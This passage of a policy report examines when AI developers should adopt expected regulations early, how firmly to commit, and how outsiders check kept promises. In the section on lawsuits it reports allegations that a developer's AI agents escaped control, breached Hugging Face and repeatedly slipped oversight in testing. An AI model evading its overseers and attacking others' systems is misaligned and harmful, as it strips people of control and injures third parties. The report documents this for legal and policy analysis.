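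- acting early: 20 + 8*p*
- waiting: 50*p*

Early adoption has the lower expected cost when 20 + 8*p* is less than 50*p*, which is true when *p* is greater than 20/42, or about 48%. On these figures, the company should adopt the rule early if the rule is at least about as likely as not to take effect.

Other costs and benefits move the break-even point. The table adds them one at a time, and each row includes the items from the rows above it.

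| Item added | Early adoption pays when | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs only | 20 + 8*p* < 50*p* | 48% |
| $6 million in benefits that don't depend on the law | 14 + 8*p* < 50*p* | 33% |
| $10 million in business lost to rivals | 24 + 8*p* < 50*p* | 57% |
| $15 million of harm to outsiders averted | 9 + 8*p* < 50*p* | 21% |

The $6 million might come from fewer security breaches or from customers who prefer a supplier with better safeguards. The $10 million might be sales the company loses because its next model comes out later. The company itself gains or loses this money, so both amounts belong in its own calculation.

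Only the public's calculation should include the $15 million, which might represent losses that hospitals and banks avoid because a cyberattack is prevented. They will not pay the developer for preventing it, so a company that considers only its own money will want the rule to have more than a 57% chance of becoming law before adopting it early. The public would want the company to adopt it at any chance above 21%. If the chance is 40%, early adoption leaves the company $7.2 million worse off on average, even though it leaves the company and outsiders $7.8 million better off in total. In cases like this, the company will act early only if it feels a duty to the people it might harm.

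The case for early adoption might be even stronger if we count the costs and benefits to society as a whole. Most of the $10 million goes to competitors, so society doesn't lose it. Excluding it, the cost of acting now is 20 − 6 − 15, or minus $1 million, so early adoption is worthwhile even if the rule never takes effect. This assumes that the competitors are about as careful as the company that adopts early. If they are much less careful, shifting sales to them could itself cause harm.

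The company's answer depends heavily on how much more it costs to comply late. In the simplest version of the example, if complying late cost $30 million instead of $50 million, the break-even probability would rise from 48% to 91%. At $28 million or less, early adoption would never pay on compliance costs alone. Large changes to the rule's text also raise the break-even point. If they cost the early complier $25 million, as they might after a rewrite like Colorado's, it would be 80%.

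Delay matters less than either of these. Suppose a legislature postpones the rule by 16 months, as the EU did for most high-risk systems, and the company could earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime. The later costs then shrink by about 12% in today's terms, and the break-even point rises from 48% to 54%. On these figures, postponement seldom turns a good decision to prepare early into a bad one.

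Some rules give companies a reason to delay compliance. In the EU, a high-risk system that is on the market before the new deadline stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A company with a stable product might never have to comply, but one that updates its product every few months will gain little from the exemption.

A company can also wait until a bill becomes law and then comply before the deadline. The lead time before the first Illinois audits, for example, is long enough for companies to prepare without rushing, and with much less doubt about what the law will say. This middle course is often the cheapest, but it does nothing to prevent harm that a model could do before the bill is signed.

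Early adoption also fails if the details come late. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that Colorado would publish its final rules only shortly before they take effect. The state held a public hearing on the draft on October 26, barely two months before the start date. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first duties. In the meantime, the state's attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that the promise doesn't bind later enforcement decisions.

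Companies should run the calculation separately for each requirement, because the probabilities and costs differ so much. They can also split a requirement into stages. Listing AI systems, naming the people responsible and writing down existing tests are cheap and would be useful under almost any version of a rule, so a company can do these now. It can leave the expensive parts, such as software built around a particular reporting form, until the text is final. If it also makes a public promise, it should include the possible liability for breaking that promise in its costs.

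### What compliance costs in practice

Real cost estimates are hard to find. Crenshaw notes that Colorado has not published any quantitative analysis of what its rules will cost businesses. The Chamber has an interest in making this complaint because it wants a later start, but without such an analysis it is hard to judge whether the timetable is reasonable.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* collects estimates of compliance costs in other fields. California estimated that complying with its consumer privacy law would initially cost businesses about $55 billion in total. Another estimate is that the average firm spends the equivalent of 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks. At that rate, a company with annual labor costs of $1 billion would spend about $13 million a year on all its regulatory work. Neither figure measures what a safety framework or an audit costs a frontier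 developer, which is an unusual kind of company. They suggest only that $20 million for a single rule, as in the example above, would be a large sum for most firms.

Complying before the technical details exist can be especially expensive. The European Parliament and Council gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The standards explaining how to meet those duties were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise compliance, and these delays had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards is continuing. A company that complied in 2026 had to interpret the act for itself and may have to redo some of the work when the standards appear.

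AI may lower these costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, will be able to do a growing share of compliance work. They could test other models for dangerous capabilities, watch for security incidents, draft transparency reports, train employees and track changes in the law. Some developers already use AI models to look for flaws in other models. This is a forecast, but a plausible one for companies whose AI models already do most of their programming.

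Some costs would not fall. An AI agent cannot guard a data center, and some forms of red-teaming require people by definition. Software also can't shorten a waiting period that a law fixes in days, such as the one Amodei proposes. This last limit is probably the most important for a frontier developer, because the time it loses to competitors may be its largest burden.

If compliance is likely to become cheaper, a company can have a reason to wait. If better tools halved the later costs in the example, to $25 million for complying late and $4 million for changes, the break-even probability would rise from 48% to 95%. The company would save money by waiting for next year's tools. But those tools would not reduce the harm that the rule could prevent in the meantime, so the gap between the company's interest and the public's would widen.

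The paper also proposes "automatability triggers", which would let a regulation take effect only when AI can do the compliance work for less than a set cost. This would protect small companies from rules they can't afford to follow. But the start date would depend on a judgment about technology, much as the European Commission wanted the start date of the high-risk duties to depend on whether standards were ready. Companies deciding when to prepare would have to forecast that judgment too.

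### How the prospect of regulation changes managers' plans

An expected rule can affect a business long before anyone complies with it. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, tested this in an online experiment with more than a thousand managers in the United States, who worked in healthcare, transportation and retail. The researchers randomly gave some of them one of four kinds of information:

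- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would have made large firms assess their AI systems;
- the approach of the federal agency that regulates the manager's own industry;
- existing laws that already apply to AI, such as those on negligence and discrimination;
- California's consumer privacy law, which was about to take effect.

A control group received none of this information. All the managers then answered questions about their plans for AI, their budgets and their hiring.

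According to the researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, managers who read about the bill in Congress planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes than the control group. The sample averaged about 3.4 processes, so this is a reduction of roughly half a process per firm. These managers also moved 3 percentage points of their AI budget into developing a strategy, mainly from employee training and buying AI products. The drop in planned use was larger in firms with less than $10 million in revenue.

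All four kinds of information made managers attach more importance to safety, but none made them more concerned about layoffs. The researchers suggest that managers respond more readily to issues they can measure, such as accidents. If so, a concrete draft rule may change a company's behavior more than a general principle would.

Reminders of existing law also reduced managers' plans to use AI, so part of the effect may come from thinking about legal risk at all, rather than from the cost of any new rule. The experiment suggests that waiting has drawbacks for a company, because managers hesitate and spend money on planning while the rule is uncertain. Adopting a sensible version of the rule early could reduce that hesitation.

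The evidence for this is indirect. The experiment measured what managers said they would do, and the peer-reviewed version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), relies on the same kind of survey. The managers worked at firms that use AI, whereas frontier developers make it and can hardly respond to regulation by using less of it. The researchers advise companies to deal with regulatory problems "at a very early stage of the investment planning process". This advice is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it, because none of the groups tried following a rule early.

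### When moving first weakens the standard

The break-even calculation assumes the company can only guess at the future rule. But a leading company can also change the rule by acting first, and economic theory suggests the change may be for the worse.

Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, studied a market where two companies sell products of different quality and the government plans to set a minimum quality standard. The outcome depends on whether the company with the better product sets its quality before or after the government acts.

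Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, an earlier version of the work, found that if the government sets the standard first, both companies improve their products, lower their prices and sell more. Society as a whole is better off, but the companies' combined profits fall because their products have become more alike.

If the company with the better product can commit to a level of quality first, the regulator responds by setting a weaker standard, and society is worse off than if the company had waited. One explanation is that a strict standard improves both products when both companies can still adjust, but only the weaker product once the better company has fixed its quality, so the regulator gains less by being strict. The better company presumably benefits, since a weaker standard leaves its rival further behind.

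The result complicates the argument that early adopters help legislators by showing them what is feasible. If a leading AI developer builds its whole safety program around one outside review a year, legislators who would otherwise have required continuous access for outside evaluators might settle for the yearly review, because a stricter rule would disrupt the one company that has already acted. The developer could cause this without lobbying and even with good intentions.

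It is unclear how well the economic model applies to frontier AI. In models of this kind, customers notice quality and pay for it, so the regulator mostly weighs prices against better products. Much of the harm from a frontier AI system would fall on people who never bought anything, and a regulator who cares about them has a reason to be strict whatever the leader has done. The AI industry also has more than two important companies, unlike the market in the model. The model suggests that early adoption could weaken regulation, but it is not evidence that this has happened to any AI law.

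The most important assumption is that the leader can't easily change its quality later. This holds for a carmaker that has built a factory around one engine, but an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework in a few weeks, and Anthropic has revised its own several times. Legislators have less reason to relax a standard for a company that could adapt to a stricter one.

Lutz and colleagues also warn about long delays between a legislature's decision to regulate and the standards that implement it, because a delay gives the leader time to commit. The EU passed its high-risk duties in 2024 and still lacked the standards two years later. A developer that adopts a draft standard during such a delay can reduce the danger by designing procedures it can tighten later and by telling the regulator what a stricter version would cost.

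## Choosing how firmly to commit

Once a company has picked a rule to adopt early, it has to decide how hard it should be to back out. Outsiders can't rely on a promise the company can drop overnight, but a promise it can never change may tie it to a mistake, such as the three-month testing cycle that Anthropic later abandoned. The best commitment would let the company tighten the rule easily but make it hard to loosen.

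### From private policy to company charter

The table orders the main forms of commitment from loosest to firmest, as they apply to a large American developer.

| Form | Who can enforce it | How the company can change it | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished policy | The company's own managers | At any time, without telling anyone | Almost nothing |
| Published safety framework | State attorneys general, where a law covers frameworks | By publishing a new version with reasons | Bad publicity, and fines for breaking the framework while it stands |
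| Pledge to a government | Usually nobody | By announcing a new position | Goodwill with officials |
| Signed code of practice (EU) | The European Commission, through the AI Act | By withdrawing, since it can't rewrite the text alone | The company must prove compliance another way |
| Contract or outside audit | The other party, in court; an auditor can also report failures | With the other party's consent, or when the contract ends | Damages, a lost customer or an unfavorable report |
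| Duty in the company's charter | Shareholders, and sometimes a state attorney general | Usually by a vote of directors and shareholders | Lawsuits and a public fight over control |

A pledge to a government can sound firmer than it is. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026 promised independent audits, internal controls to monitor their models, and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. According to Duball, nobody announced a way to enforce any of this. Zuckerberg told reporters the pledge was "a start".

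A signed code has more legal weight, because a developer that leaves the EU code must still obey the AI Act. Other governments could make leaving harder by recognizing the same code. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that arrangement, a developer that withdrew from the code would have had to prove its compliance again in both the EU and California.

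Contracts are easy to enforce, but customers mostly bargain for their own protection. A bank may insist that a developer keep its data secure, but it has little reason to pay for tests that protect strangers from biological weapons.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where both are incorporated, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue directors for neglecting that balance, so people injured by a model cannot. OpenAI accepted a stronger duty when it restructured in October 2025. It agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission, not profits, when making safety and security decisions. That duty is hard to remove, but it is very general and doesn't specify how long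 to test a model or who may inspect it. A company could hardly amend its charter every time testing methods improve, so companies put their precise rules in documents they can change more easily.

### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

Even a promise with no penalty attached can have legal consequences. Federal and state consumer laws forbid companies to mislead customers about things that matter to them, so a company may be liable for saying that it takes a precaution when it does not, even if no law required the precaution. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule at the federal level, but Duball noticed that it was missing from Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

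States have been more active. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company had used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and sued on November 16.

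California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies heavily on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested experimental models in secure environments and monitored them constantly. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading, that the company broke its own internal policies, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its AI agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. According to Bonta, the company has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

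California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The allegations are unproven. If OpenAI had promised less monitoring, the state's deception claim would be weaker, but its separate claim that the company's conduct is a public nuisance would not, because that claim depends on the danger to the public.

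Securities law protects investors in a similar way. If a listed developer tells investors it tests every model before release, then skips a test, and its share price falls when the public finds out, investors could sue to recover their losses. Courts are less willing to punish vague statements. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, partly because such a code expresses aspirations and does not guarantee that everyone will meet them.

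A company that sells shares must also disclose what could go wrong, and its opponents can use the disclosure. Anthropic warned in its 2026 share offering documents that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits suing Anthropic and four other developers quote that warning and argue that the companies know they cannot control their systems and that a court should intervene.

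Negligence law can bind a company even if it has made no commitments. An injured person can recover damages from a company that failed to take reasonable care, and courts consider common practice when they decide what was reasonable. If most frontier developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, a developer that skips the test will have more trouble defending its conduct. So companies that adopt a precaution early may gradually raise the legal standard for those that don't.

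A company can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats lacked working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugboats carried radios at the time.

Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on this rule in its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It sued under the state's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

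### Complaints under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The company decides most of what goes into the framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune.

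The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times in 2026. Its first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intended. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it was confident that it had complied. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods.

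The second dispute concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that the older document includes no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face breach had just illustrated.

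OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case a court would have to decide whether the company also had to publish them. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk, as O'Melveny explains.

The Midas Project can complain, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Bonta brought his November case under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

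### The incentive to promise less

Deception law, securities law and SB 53 all punish companies for failing to live up to their own statements, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to say less. A promise to "consider testing where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every model for loss of control.

Many frameworks already contain language of the second kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and the frameworks often left unclear who would make the final decision. Every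 company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

The scores measure documents rather than conduct, so a company with a low score may still be careful in practice. The penalties in SB 53 probably didn't cause the vagueness, because they took effect only in January 2026. But they give companies a reason to stay vague, especially because the law doesn't make clear what counts as breaking a framework. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore be much more specific without inventing anything new.

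A developer could also split its promises between two documents and put few of them in the legally enforceable one. OpenAI's two frameworks don't fit that pattern neatly, since only the one it wrote for regulators covers loss of control. Legislators can limit the problem by specifying what a framework must contain, as New York did when it required ten topics. Vague wording also won't help a company much in a negligence case, where the court judges what the company did.

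### Promises that depend on competitors

A company that fears falling behind less careful competitors can make its promise conditional by offering to do more if others join or reserving the right to do less if they don't. Anthropic has done both in successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Version | What Anthropic promised or changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind |
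| 2.0, October 2024 | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures |
| 2.1, March 2025 | It added a threshold for weapons of mass destruction and split its threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | It removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard had to withstand |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and put its commitments about competitors in an appendix |
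| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | It kept this structure, including the appendix |

The first version had only a narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments. Any careless developer could trigger the 2024 exception. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already created the danger, its own model would add little to it. It said it would admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate if it lowered its safeguards.

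Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the company's general 2023 promise to pause except in an emergency. Anthropic now promises to delay only under certain conditions, such as having a clear lead. GovAI notes that Anthropic commits only to "strive to advance" its recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic made the change because its thresholds were ambiguous and it feared pausing alone. From the start, it had reserved the right to revise the policy, and it has done so often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect five weeks after version 3.0, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

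Critics suspect that companies revise their commitments more for convenience than because of what they have learned. The Midas Project says that across the industry, when commitments conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way". The timing of version 2.2 supports this somewhat, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. But a company also learns most about a standard when it tries to apply it, so the timing doesn't settle which explanation is right. Anthropic at least keeps a public log of its changes. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weaker promise.

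OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company announced, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk has really changed.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
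- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues object that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards across the industry could weaken together. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases a similar model whose safeguards block only 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still block more than the competitor. A third developer with the same exception could then settle at 65%. OpenAI's third condition might prevent its drop to 70%, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

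A company can avoid this downward slide by promising to do more if others do, but the condition may never be met. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' level of safety, for example, applies only if all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of showing this, all five would do so only 33% of the time, and at least four would do so 74% of the time. A promise to act once most leading developers have acted would therefore take effect much more often, but the company would have to accept some risk from a holdout.

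### Why competitors can't simply agree to wait

Developers who are each willing to delay if the others do could agree to delay together, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act in the United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. A pact among leading developers to hold back their next models for three months would look a lot like an agreement to restrict supply.

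Antitrust authorities have acted against carmakers for agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. AI developers would have a stronger defense because they would be delaying a more dangerous product rather than a safer one, but that defense might still fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding.

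A company is free to delay a model on its own and to say publicly why, but it should be careful how it addresses its competitors. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. A conditional promise about safety is much easier to defend than an offer about prices, especially if the condition concerns evidence of risk rather than release dates or market share.

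Competitors can share safety research and write technical standards together, as long as they don't use the process to limit competition. American law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would slow them all down. If Congress required a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, developers would not need an agreement with each other to observe it.

### What an outsider can rely on

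Precise wording makes a commitment much easier to check. The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how one reads a sentence in OpenAI's framework, while anyone can look up whether OpenAI published a risk tier for GPT-6 Astra. A deadline also makes a commitment easier to check, because a company can indefinitely put off anything it promises to do "over time".

Companies will sometimes need to change their commitments, so outsiders should also look at when and how they can do so. OpenAI's exception for careless competitors is open to abuse, but unlike a general right to revise the document, it specifies the event that would trigger a change and requires a public admission. Notice is most useful before a change. Anthropic said in its 2023 policy that it would publish updates before they took effect, whereas the New York and Illinois laws let a developer explain a change after making it.

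Finally, someone outside the company should be able to object. This could be an attorney general, a customer with a contract or an auditor who is free to publish. A developer that wanted to adopt the Illinois audit requirement early could combine all of these features in a short commitment:

> By June 30, 2027, an auditor with no financial interest in our company will check whether we followed our safety framework and will publish its conclusions. We will withdraw this commitment only if Illinois repeals its audit requirement, and only after 60 days' public notice, during which the auditor may publish its objections.

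On July 1, 2027, anyone could look for the auditor's conclusions and see whether the company had kept its word.

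## Checking whether adopted standards are kept

Anyone can check whether an auditor's report appeared by a given date. Most of AI companies' promises are harder to check because they are worded more loosely and concern conduct inside the company. So far, outsiders have relied mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators, one of which is whether the company runs a program to detect insider threats.

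Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgments each. They used only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024, and they gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the other cases by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first group. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat program.

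The totals can mislead because every indicator counts equally. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights, so a company that disclosed nothing about that security could still score 90%. Companies scored highest on watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, averaging 92%. But half of them made no audio or image models and got those points without doing anything.

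A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a detailed account of security could help a thief. Some of the companies build few models of their own, so the promise about weights hardly applied to them. Still, security concerns don't justify disclosing nothing, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all described some of their practices.

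The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment didn't define what protecting children involves, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step.

The method also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they had good reason to advertise anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and the researchers suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Measuring the pledge's effect would require knowing what the companies did before they signed, or comparing them with similar companies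 that never signed. The researchers propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether the commitment changed their behavior.

### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because publication was part of the promise. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to show how they had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit on February 10, 2025, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records. (ITU is the United Nations agency for digital technologies.)

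Ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a safety policy, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The count includes xAI even though it had only a draft at the February 2025 deadline and released its final version that August.

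Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts IBM and Samsung as failures too, which brings the total to eight. The eight include all three Chinese companies that signed.

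The most recent evidence is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. As of June 3, 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published a framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish one. The confirmed total therefore remains 12.

A company without a published framework may still have one. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU code, which requires companies to give European regulators a framework. Doing so doesn't fulfill its Seoul promise to publish one. Companies may also test their models without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results. They also cite a survey of 13 Chinese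 developers in which only three had published any results from risk evaluations.

### Ratings of frameworks and companies

In their December 2025 evaluation, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure the quality of companies' frameworks, which can't be judged by counting them. On each criterion, a company got 0% if its framework never mentioned a practice, 50% if it described the practice but left important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A commitment worded "we will" earned more than one worded "we may". One or two researchers drafted the scores and two others reviewed them, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

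OpenAI (33%) scored just below Anthropic, and both scored well above G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write its framework, and they disclose this conflict of interest. Because the criteria come from much older industries, a low score partly reflects how young the field is.

Their most useful finding for an outside judge is how the wording changed when companies revised their frameworks:

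| Framework | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | It "may" give outside red teams unredacted documents |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | A danger threshold for speeding up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating" compared with historical rates |
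| Google DeepMind, version 2 to version 3 | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" oversees them |

xAI's draft had also set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final version without them. xAI gave no reason for the change. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results.

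Revisions can also strengthen a framework, so a fair record of them includes what a company adds as well as what it removes. The Future of Life Institute, for example, credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company.

The institute's index covers much more than frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from benchmark results to whistleblower policies. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

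Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for extreme risks from future AI systems. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

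The index measures more than whether companies keep their promises. Companies can also gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse both and still keep every commitment it has made. The institute also acknowledges that it can't judge how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose their security measures.

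The table compares the results for companies that appear in at least two of the three assessments.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Quality of framework, 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
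| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The percentages measure different things, so OpenAI's fall from 83% to 33% doesn't mean its conduct got worse. The companies' ranking is more informative and fairly consistent, with OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places each time. But all three assessments rely heavily on what companies disclose, so they may agree partly because more open companies score higher on all of them.

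### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Two older American industries tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. The chemical manufacturers' trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the program's first decade, members assessed their own progress, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

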